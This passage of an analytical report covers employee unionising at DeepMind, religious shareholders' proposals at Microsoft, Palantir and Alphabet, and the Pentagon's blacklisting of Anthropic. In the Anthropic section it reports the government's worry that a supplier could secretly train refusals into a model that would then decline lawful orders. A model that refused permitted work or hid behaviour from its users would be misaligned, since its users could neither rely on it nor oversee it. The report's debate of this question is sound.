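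The union's headline figure of 98% support came from a vote of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind, not of the roughly 1,000 staff the union would represent. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, included Google's reply that there had been "no vote to unionize". Two weeks later Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the British public body that mediates workplace disputes. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the CWU predicted a formal ballot within months. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that a ballot of about 1,200 staff was coming soon. The union needs a majority of the votes cast, and organisers hope that over half the office will take part.

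If the union wins the ballot, the next dispute will probably be about what it may negotiate. When Google turned down voluntary recognition, its spokesperson described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). Management now argues that the law limits the union to such matters and gives it no say over which contracts the company takes. If management is right, the workers could win the ballot and still have no right to bargain over the military contracts that led them to organise.

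Union recognition would still give employees more than a petition can, because a union can outlast its founders and organise a strike. The CWU has talked of "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models, though she says DeepMind is not close to one.

A right to refuse particular projects would help less than it seems to, because most of DeepMind's contribution to military work is Gemini itself. An engineer could decline to customise software for an army, but anyone who improves Gemini improves the version on classified networks. "The things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways," a DeepMind researcher told Fortune. That researcher could refuse completely only by no longer working on the company's main product. The demand for an independent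 ethics body addresses the problem better, because that body could review the contract before Google signs.

The law has also helped the unions directly. In November, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, including the one at King's Cross in London (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

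### Why the second campaign achieved less

A DeepMind researcher who supports the union told Fortune that employees' leverage had never been very direct. It came from pointing out a problem and making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. The common explanations for the 2026 defeat all concern either how much trouble employees could cause or how much the work was worth to the company.

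Many explanations of employees' reduced influence start with the job market. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology industry had weakened staff, and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. Current employees agreed. This probably helps to explain why far fewer people signed in 2026, although Google had grown a lot in the meantime. It explains Google's decision less well, because Google was willing to upset some of the most sought-after employees in the industry. The campaign's leaders worked at DeepMind, which, according to Steinhorn, has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people.

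Fear of dismissal is harder to assess. In April 2024 Google fired 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. It fired more in the following days, bringing the total to about 50, according to No Tech for Apartheid. Microsoft fired five employees over similar protests in 2025. Google staff told the BBC they were afraid to speak, and several would talk only anonymously. They cited the contract clause against criticism and the risk to their careers, but none of those quoted mentioned the 2024 dismissals.

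The dismissals may have affected how employees protested more than whether they did. The 2026 campaign relied on letters, and none of the reports about it mentions anyone losing a job for signing. Turner rejected sit-ins because he thought they wouldn't work. Microsoft had also fired protesters, but in September 2025 it cut off part of the Israeli military's service, so a company that fires protesters can still make concessions when other pressure is strong enough.

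There is better evidence that Google made it harder for staff to organise. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. Turner's methods fit her description. He understood that Google discouraged organising in large internal channels, so he posted his views in one, noted who reacted with a heart, and wrote to those people privately about the petition. Another researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had never heard of the April letter.

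The secrecy of classified work did not keep employees from campaigning, because the press had reported the likely terms in February. Secrecy will matter more from now on. The Maven protesters objected to a known use of their work, but even Google may not find out how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Unless somebody leaks, employees will have no particular incident to protest.

Google signed the 2026 deal before most employees knew, but that can't explain why they lost that campaign after winning the one over Maven. Google had also signed the Maven contract before staff learned of it, and in 2026 they had two months' warning. The difference in 2026 was that Google stayed quiet after signing. It never announced the deal internally, and many employees were still unaware of it a week later.

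OpenAI's experience shows how much that silence may have mattered. The company announced its Pentagon agreement at once. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and by 2 March OpenAI had won a firmer surveillance clause, even though it had already signed. Its employees cannot take all the credit, because OpenAI also faced the boycott and was the first company to break ranks with Anthropic. Google's agreement with the Pentagon came two months later, when the subject was less new, and drew much less attention. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune suspected that Google was hoping people had "moved on".

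Rivals were ready to take Google's place both in 2018, when the Pentagon found others to continue Maven, and in 2026. The bigger change was in the risk of refusing. In 2018 Google lost a contract and some goodwill. By 2026 it had seen the Pentagon order its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Google does far more business with the government than Anthropic did. Turner thinks fear of the administration also kept prominent AI researchers outside Google from speaking up. He cannot prove that, and Google has not said fear influenced its decision. But the threat was real, and it probably did more than anything inside Google to change how the company weighed refusing.

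Google's leaders had also changed their minds, accepting the case for national security work when they deleted the list of refusals in 2025. Employees in 2026 were therefore asking them to reverse a settled policy, whereas Google had no settled policy on such work in 2018.

The 2018 concession was also easier because Google could let its Maven contract expire instead of breaking it. The classified agreement will presumably come up for renewal too, and DeepMind's staff may have a union by then. But the agreement's length is not public, so the staff do not know when renewal is due.

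## Religious investors and shareholder votes

Employees who protest publicly against a contract can lose their jobs, a risk shareholders don't face. In the United States, someone with a few thousand dollars of a company's stock can put a question to a shareholder vote. Religious investors, including several orders of Catholic sisters, have led or joined such challenges at Microsoft, the data-analysis company Palantir and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

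### How a proposal reaches a vote

Before its annual meeting, an American public company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which lists the matters up for a vote and lets them vote without attending. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to include proposals from qualifying shareholders. Under Rule 14a-8, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The proposal and the argument for it can total up to 500 words, and the board usually prints its reasons for opposing the proposal alongside.

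Winning the vote would not require the company to act. Sister Susan Francois, treasurer of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, told the Catholic news outlet Global Sisters Report (2026) that her side could win every vote and "the board doesn't have to do anything". Shareholder proposals are nearly always advisory because state law gives directors the power to run the company.

A proposal that loses can come back if enough shareholders supported it. The company may refuse to print it again if its support at the latest vote was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. Only votes on the same subject in the past five years count, and the company can refuse only until three years after the latest vote.

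The proposals at Microsoft, Palantir and Alphabet asked for reports and assessments, and none asked the company to ban a use or end a contract. A practical reason is that Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude proposals about its ordinary business, which would usually include its choice of customers. A request for a report on a broad human rights question is much harder to exclude. These investors were asking for due diligence, and even complete success would not have established a red line.

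### The religious filers and their reasons

The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace led the filing at Palantir, and another Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, leads the 2026 filing at Microsoft through its Eastern American Area. Both work with Investor Advocates for Social Justice, a New Jersey organisation that supports religious investors' campaigns. Protestant investors have also filed proposals. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) filed a similar one at Palantir with the Lutheran-linked Portico Benefit Services and an order of Catholic priests, and the United Church of Canada's pension plan filed one on AI oversight at Alphabet.

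Francois said that sisters usually buy only the minimum number of shares needed to file a shareholder proposal at a controversial company. Her own congregation, however, bought its Palantir shares as an ordinary investment, after it sold its fossil fuel holdings and moved the money into finance and technology. That gives the congregation a somewhat better answer to the complaint that activists buy shares only to cause trouble.

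The sisters hope to change what directors discuss. Katie McCloskey, a vice president at Mercy Investment Services, which invests for the Sisters of Mercy, compared a proposal to a loudspeaker because every shareholder then has to consider the alleged harm. The sisters generally talk to executives privately first and file a proposal only when the talks break down or stall, as they did at Palantir. They stayed away from an April 2026 protest at Palantir's New York office, where police arrested 15 people, because they thought joining would undermine the talks.

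Since May 2026, religious investors have also cited *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, or teaching letter, on artificial intelligence. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026) quoted its statement that "responsibility must be clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design AI to those who rely on it for decisions. The letter is useful to investors filing shareholder proposals because suppliers often place responsibility on the customer, as Nick Clegg did when Meta opened Llama to the US military. If designers are also responsible, a company has to find out how its customers use its AI.

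The sisters filed the Palantir proposal in December 2025, before the encyclical was published, so the encyclical cannot have prompted it. The encyclical's effect on the vote is also hard to detect. The largest supporters the sisters named were public pension funds and Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, which have no reason to follow the Pope. The encyclical probably matters more for keeping religious investors together. Catholic, Protestant, Jewish, Buddhist and Hindu representatives had already signed a letter supporting the proposal before the encyclical was published.

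Religious arguments appear mostly in the filers' press statements, since the proposals have to persuade fund managers. The 2025 Microsoft proposal cites the UN Guiding Principles and legal, operational and reputational risks, but doesn't mention faith. Francois sees no conflict between faith and financial concerns, and argues that checking whether a human rights policy works is good for profits as well as for people.

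### Microsoft's due diligence

Investors pressed Microsoft in July 2025 by filing a shareholder proposal. *Risky Business* (2025), their briefing for other shareholders, gives the filing date as 1 July and counts 59 filers with more than $80 million of shares between them. They filed five weeks before The Guardian revealed Unit 8200's archive.

The filers asked Microsoft's board for a report on how well the company's due diligence prevents, finds and deals with customers who use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war. Their text, which the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) published in *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, cites Microsoft's admission that it could not see into customers' own machines. The filers called this a significant gap in its due diligence.

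Microsoft already said it carried out continuing due diligence in line with the Guiding Principles, and its board recommended voting against the proposal. Of the two main proxy advisers, firms that advise large investors on how to vote, Glass Lewis opposed the proposal and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) supported it, according to the Anti-Defamation League (ADL 2025), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also supported it. The proposal won 26.34% of the vote on 5 December 2025.

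The filers held only a minute fraction of Microsoft's shares, so they had persuaded many much larger investors. Their 26% was slightly below average. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 27.9% in the 2026 season. That average includes proposals on matters such as voting rights, which tend to do better than social ones, so the Microsoft result was respectable for its type. A separate 2025 proposal, for a human rights assessment of Microsoft's data centres in Saudi Arabia and other countries with poor records, won over 27%.

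Microsoft partly cut off the Israeli defence ministry more than two months before the vote, so the vote cannot have caused that decision. Microsoft published the summary of its investigation after the vote, in June 2026, but had promised to publish the findings when it opened the second review. The vote may have made Microsoft more likely to keep that promise. The filers still did not get the report they had asked for, because the summary announced changes to the company's checks without assessing how well the checks had worked.

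The filers tried again with a group that held more stock. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that 56 shareholders, led by the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's stock, almost four times as much as the previous year's group. They object that the June summary does not explain the investigation's methods, establish whether anyone used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza, offer a remedy to those harmed, or set deadlines for the promised changes.

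Employees had been raising the same risks since 2024, and the filers also argue that Microsoft's firing of protesters may discourage staff from reporting harm internally. If so, the firings would weaken the anonymous reporting channel that Microsoft announced in June.

Shareholders are due to vote on the new proposal on 8 December 2026, and it may get less support than the last one. On 5 December Targeted News Service carried an ADL release welcoming advice from ISS and Glass Lewis to vote against two Israel-related human rights proposals at Microsoft, presumably including this one. ISS had supported the filers a year earlier. Microsoft's June summary may have given some investors a reason to think the problem was under control. The proposal needs 15% of the vote to be eligible for resubmission the next year.

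### Palantir and the founders' votes

Palantir's software combines data from many sources so that customers can search and analyse it. Its customers include armies, police forces and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked the company to conduct and publish a human rights impact assessment of its products and services. Besides military work, their request covered tracking people for deportation, predictive policing, using medical data to locate undocumented immigrants, and merging separate government records into one system.

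Palantir put the proposal on the ballot but opposed it. The board said an assessment would yield no "materially useful information" and cited its confidentiality duties. It had also called media reports about its work misleading. Aaron Acosta of Investor Advocates for Social Justice answered that inaccurate reporting was a reason for an independent assessment, which would dispel any false allegations.

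The proposal had considerable support outside the churches. In February 2026, the New York City Comptroller separately urged Palantir to commission an independent assessment of its work for ICE and the Department of Homeland Security. In May, 34 investors managing over $336 billion wrote to the board. At the meeting on 3 June, New York City's pension funds, the Californian state pension fund CalPERS, the British fund manager L&G and Norges Bank were among those that voted in favour.

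The proposal won 13% of the vote. Palantir's Class F stock gives its founders Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel a combined 49.999999% of the voting power. Investor Advocates for Social Justice calculated that, excluding those votes and other insider-held shares, 56% of the remaining votes supported the proposal.

This non-insider support is an estimate that assumes every insider voted with management. That is very likely true of the founders, but it can't be confirmed from Palantir's published totals. The estimate also measures votes rather than people, so investors count in proportion to their shares. Even so, it is the best available evidence that Palantir's outside investors wanted the assessment and that its founders' shares kept them from winning.

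Palantir still refuses to carry out an assessment. Investor Advocates for Social Justice reported in October 2026 that the company says binding confidentiality agreements prevent it from doing so. The sisters have refiled their proposal for 2027, citing further allegations, including the deaths of 123 children in military attacks on Iran.

They may not be able to keep doing this for long, even under the present rules. If 13% of all votes equals 56% of non-insider votes, non-insiders cast only about 23% of the total. With similar turnout, the proposal would need support from roughly 65% of them to reach the 15% required after a second vote. After a third vote it would need 25%, and it would fall short even if every non-insider voted for it.

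ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, sold its Palantir shares instead. Pension funds in several US states reportedly face pressure from their members to do the same. Nobody has shown that ABP's sale changed what Palantir does, and the fund gave up its votes. Those votes had less influence at Palantir than they would have had elsewhere, because the founders can block any proposal. The sisters kept their shares, so they can still submit another proposal.

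### Alphabet and the arithmetic of Class B

Zevin Asset Management, a firm that specialises in socially responsible investing, led the filing of Proposal 11 at Alphabet on behalf of two clients. The coalition of more than 40 investors behind the proposal included Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim firm, whose Joshua Brockwell worried that Google would lose talent because students had pledged not to work there. Together the members managed $1.15 trillion, but they held $2.2 billion of Alphabet stock, less than 1% of the company, according to Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*.

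The filers wanted a report on how gaps in Alphabet's governance could lead its products to assist "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" by governments that overreach, with recommendations for reducing the risk. They cited Project Nimbus as an example. Their concern grew after Google in 2025 deleted its list of uses it would refuse, which makes this the proposal most closely connected to the removal of a limit.

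Marcela Pinilla of Zevin said investors wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its technology and would intervene if it found misuse. If the leaked terms of the Nimbus contract are accurate, they forbid Google to restrict Israel's use, which would make an honest answer awkward for the company.

Alphabet's board replied that it already had a "robust, multi-layered framework for data privacy and security" and disclosed enough. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, announced that it would vote for the proposal anyway. On 5 June 2026 the proposal received 6.01% of the vote.

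*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings, offers a way to estimate how much of that defeat came from the founders. It removes all the votes of Class B shares, which insiders hold almost exclusively. Each of the 835.8 million Class B shares carries ten votes, which gives the class 58.9% of the voting power with 6.9% of the shares.

Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes on Proposal 11, counting abstentions, and 744 million of them were in favour. If every Class B share voted against it, the holders of ordinary voting shares cast the other 4,012 million votes:

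744 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = 744 ÷ 4,012 ≈ 18.5%

The result depends on the assumption that all the Class B shares voted against the proposal. The vendor calls this method conservative, but for a shareholder proposal it gives the highest estimate of outside support. Directors and executives hold 92.2% of the Class B stock. If the holders of the other 7.8% had not voted, outsiders would have cast more of the votes against, and support among them would have been about 16%. It would be lower still if some Class B holders had voted in favour.

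Either way, more than four-fifths of the outside votes did not support Proposal 11. The founders had enough votes to defeat it alone, but it would have failed without them. At Palantir, by contrast, a heavily defeated proposal wins a majority under the same kind of calculation. Alphabet's outside investors were willing to oppose management on other subjects. A proposal to give every share one vote won 31.1% overall and, on the same assumption, 95.9% when Class B shares are excluded.

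Founder-class shares also affect whether a proposal can be refiled, because the SEC's thresholds are based on all votes. The estimates below apply those thresholds to the turnout at each company's latest vote.

| | Microsoft, 2025 | Palantir, 2026 | Alphabet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall support | 26.34% | 13% | 6.01% |
| Estimated non-insider support | Close to the overall figure, since founders have no extra votes | 56% | 18.5% |
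| Non-insider support needed to return after a second vote | About 15% | About 65% | About 46% |
| Non-insider support needed to return after a third vote | About 25% | More than 100% | About 77% |

A proposal on Nimbus could appear again in 2027, since 6.01% is just above the 5% threshold. It would then need more than twice as much outside support to appear a third time.

### The case against the proposals

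JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the ADL, has campaigned against the Microsoft and Alphabet proposals. JLens and the ADL argue that the proposals single out Israel. They described the 2025 Microsoft proposal as a one-country campaign that was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel and had nothing to do with protecting shareholders. They objected to Alphabet's Proposal 11 because it focused on Project Nimbus.

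The text of the Microsoft proposal does not fit that description very well. The request names no country and covers misuse by any customer. The supporting argument begins with Israel and includes the allegation of genocide, but it also discusses Chinese companies that went through Microsoft's start-up programme and later worked with police in Xinjiang. The 2026 filers added Saudi Arabia and American immigration enforcement.

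JLens has a better point about what a report might lead to. No Azure for Apartheid would surely use any damaging findings to argue that Microsoft should end all its work for the Israeli military, so an investor who supports the contracts has reason to oppose the inquiry. But the same findings would matter to a shareholder with no view on the war, because Microsoft had already missed one serious breach of its own terms.

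Jewish investors disagree among themselves. JLens runs a Jewish Investor Network of more than 35 institutions with $12 billion in communal capital. Another group using that name supports the 2026 Microsoft proposal, which some of its members co-filed, and says that Jewish values require the pursuit of justice and respect for every human life.

Boards more often object that a report would duplicate what they already publish. That is a fair reply to a request for a policy, but the Microsoft filers asked whether the policy worked. Microsoft had published plenty of procedures by May 2025 and still failed to find the archive. Outsiders also can't easily assess Alphabet's claim that its framework is sound, because the parts that matter for Nimbus are in a contract the company will not discuss.

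Palantir's confidentiality objection is a better reason to limit what it publishes than to do nothing. The UN Guiding Principles allow companies to leave legitimately confidential commercial information out of their reports. Palantir could assess its work privately and publish the method, the kinds of risk it found and what it changed. For classified work, the published version might have too little detail to satisfy the sisters, and they would have no way to check it, but they would still learn whether anyone had assessed the work.

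The large index funds are a bigger practical obstacle than any of these arguments. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode together own over 22% of Palantir. BlackRock and Vanguard opposed all or nearly all shareholder proposals in 2025, according to a report by the campaign group Majority Action that Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites. In another report, the shareholder group As You Sow found that several large asset managers sided with a company's management more often when they had business with the company.

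How these four voted on the Palantir proposal is unknown. Their reluctance matters more than other investors' because an index fund cannot sell a company it dislikes while that company stays in the index. The fund can object only by voting or by talking privately with the company, and it may prefer private talks because they leave no public record.

### The rule that gives small investors a place on the ballot

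On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the commission's powers and that state law and each company's governing documents should decide when a proposal goes to shareholders. The SEC also thinks the rule has become a way to influence companies, which its creators never intended, and that it has kept states from developing their own rules.

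Even if the SEC is right about its legal powers, it might be wrong that shareholders would be better off. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), which argues for lobbying Congress against the change, points out that boards can often alter a company's bylaws without a shareholder vote. It also reports that the SEC estimated savings of about $39.6 million a year, roughly $49,000 per proposal, but put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. An estimate that leaves out the benefits cannot settle whether the rule is worth its cost.

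A second amendment would affect filers who pursued a proposal without using the rule. If the company left the proposal off its proxy card, it could still vote on it on behalf of shareholders who returned the card, unless they had ticked a box to prevent this. A congregation would have to pay to send its own materials to other investors, and management might then vote those shareholders' stock against the proposal.

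Companies that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal used to ask SEC staff whether they would object, and the staff's answer usually settled the matter. In August 2026 the staff stopped answering the remaining requests, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and Pustulka, 2026). The company now decides for itself, and an investor who disagrees has to consider suing. Microsoft had already left out an investor's proposal without waiting for the staff's view in October 2025, saying he had missed the deadline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan*. He maintained that he had filed on time.

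Comments on the SEC's proposal closed on 20 November, and a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings, though lawsuits could delay it. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) also reports fears of a "race to bottom" in which states compete for companies by offering weaker shareholder rights.

In September, Holloway (2026) reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft had promised to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does. Microsoft agreed to this in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that had filed a proposal asking for it, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. The group also filed at Procter & Gamble and Oracle. Its campaign was not religious, and its members would disagree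 with the sisters about much else, but both depend on small shareholders being able to put proposals on the ballot.

The settlement gives the Microsoft filers some protection for another year, but it doesn't help those at Palantir and Alphabet, where founders control the vote and a board would risk little by dropping all outside proposals. Without the federal rule, the sisters' best chance at those two companies might be to find a pension fund large enough to meet whatever conditions the company set.

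### What the votes have changed

No shareholder vote on government work at Google, Palantir or Microsoft has restored or protected a limit on that work. Google has not reinstated its list of uses it would refuse, and Palantir has not even agreed to an assessment. Microsoft enforced a limit, but before its shareholders voted. The filers never asked for a ban, so the lack of one is weak evidence about what investors would support.

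A report might still have helped with enforcement. A serious study of Microsoft's due diligence would have had to explain how the company's first review missed the archive. A study of Google's would have had to address whether the company can intervene under Nimbus. Neither study would have let either company see more of what its customers do, but both would have made it harder for them to cite policies they could not enforce.

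Filing proposals has achieved more where companies preferred to settle. In 2022 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace filed a proposal asking Microsoft to report whether its lobbying matched its principles on AI, human rights and racial justice. Microsoft agreed to disclose more about its lobbying and to involve a board committee in reviewing it, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors*. The 2026 settlement on proposal rights came about the same way. In both cases the company gave investors information or procedural changes that had little effect on its business. No comparable settlement has limited what a military customer may do.

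Filers also claim credit for changes that follow a defeat. McCloskey said she had often seen boards act on an issue after a proposal failed to win a majority. That is plausible, since directors dislike public disputes with large investors, but it is hard to verify when the board gives another reason. The analysis of Alphabet's meeting cites the risk and compliance committee Alphabet created in October 2025 as a sign that the proposal from the United Church of Canada's pension plan influenced the company. But the committee predated the vote by about eight months, and Alphabet used it as an argument against the proposal, so it may have had nothing to do with the filers.

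The most certain gain from the filing is a public record. Palantir has now had to state that its contracts prevent it from assessing its effect on human rights, and pension funds and legislators can use that answer when they decide whether to deal with the company. The sisters had been asking in private before they filed. If they had not filed, nobody outside those talks would have known Palantir's answer, or that holders of most of the independent votes found it inadequate.

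Filers could use the same procedure to make it harder for companies to quietly loosen their limits on military and surveillance use, as Amazon and OpenAI did. A proposal could ask a company to publish every change to those limits, with the reasons and the names of any outside experts it consulted. This would still be a request for a report, the kind of proposal that has stayed on the ballot, and a board would struggle to argue that describing its own public rules breaches a customer's confidence.

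## When the government punishes a company for its limits

Employees and investors have mostly pressed companies to adopt or keep limits, but in 2026 the US government used its powers to try to make Anthropic drop two. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reached opposite rulings on that decision.

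### The ultimatum

The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for about two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. The Pentagon recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before March 2026.

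The private talks over new terms stayed polite. In a January email, Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowing how Claude behaves and fails, not from second-guessing the Pentagon's operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted different terms. But the two sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

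The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, other agencies and anyone who worked with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to work with and the second that the government needed its product.

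Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that agencies that depended on it had six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts.

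Agencies complied within hours. The federal personnel office blocked Claude, the government's purchasing agency withdrew Anthropic's models from its AI platform, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything "ASAP".

Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei for the Pentagon, wrote the four-page risk assessment, which is dated one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion. The Pentagon's own rules assign the job of writing these assessments to its under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March, the same day Michael told Amodei that they were very close to a deal.

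### Two lawsuits

Hegseth's decision relied on two supply-chain laws. Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. According to *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026), Anthropic's main claims in the California case were that the government had ignored the procedure Congress set, punished the company for its views and denied it a fair hearing.

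Early court rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the first law. On 8 April three judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law. According to Krumins, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

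The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called this "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. This was an overstatement, as National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* pointed out, because the judges had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful. In June the Pentagon reviewed its decision at Anthropic's request and upheld it.

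In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement, and officials tied it to what the company had been saying. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as one reason it had become a threat.

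Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic could therefore win completely and still not get its contract back, because the law protected it from punishment for criticising the Pentagon but didn't entitle it to the Pentagon's business.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

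### The case for treating a supplier's values as a risk

The Pentagon first argued, in a court declaration by Michael on 17 March, that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later, and the government eventually told Lin that live access to the model was not its "true concern". Anthropic has no such access, as described earlier.

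The government's remaining argument was about future versions of Claude. A model's behaviour comes from its training, and nobody can yet discover all of it by examining the finished model. Anthropic trains every version and has public moral views about what armies should do with Claude. It could train its limits into the next version without saying so, and soldiers would find out when the model refused a task. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* reported that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals judges in May that the Pentagon had lost trust in the company because such limits "could be only known in practice". Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

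Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the point less dramatically in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". An officer planning an operation does need to know whether the software will work as it did last month, whatever the supplier's reasons for changing it.

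Anthropic replied that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it. The company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that if the tests did not satisfy Hegseth, he could decline to buy the next model. Dunbar also said that Anthropic could not currently train the weapons limit into Claude even if it wanted to, because the model would have to detect whether a human was involved in the decision. That makes a hidden version of this limit unlikely, although a cruder refusal to discuss targets would be easy enough to train.

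The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so all that set Anthropic apart was the Pentagon's loss of trust in it. Open refusal is an odd reason to lose trust in a supplier, since one planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. Still, a company that trains its moral commitments into its models is somewhat more likely than its rivals to produce one that refuses an order. That is a fair reason to buy from someone else, but it does not justify ordering the bootmaker's accountants to stop using Claude. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for that part of his order.

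### How both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different laws. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains how much depended on a few verbs.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, first enacted in the 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
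| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether motive matters | Yes, the law targets covert hostile acts | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
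| Hearing beforehand | Required, since nothing was urgent | Unnecessary, since a later chance to respond was enough |
| Outcome | Against the government on the designation, the federal ban and the ban on contractors | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

The D.C. Circuit took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Anthropic fits both definitions because it shapes Claude through training and declines to allow certain uses. Judge Katsas accepted that the company acts "with noble intentions" but found that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. He also rejected the suggestion that the Pentagon could keep an old version of Claude, because it could not rely on AI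 systems "trapped in amber".

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so neither court has overruled the other on what its statute means. Under these rulings, Anthropic is shut out of the Pentagon's own systems, even where a contractor would build Claude into them, but can sell to civilian agencies and to defence contractors for unrelated work.

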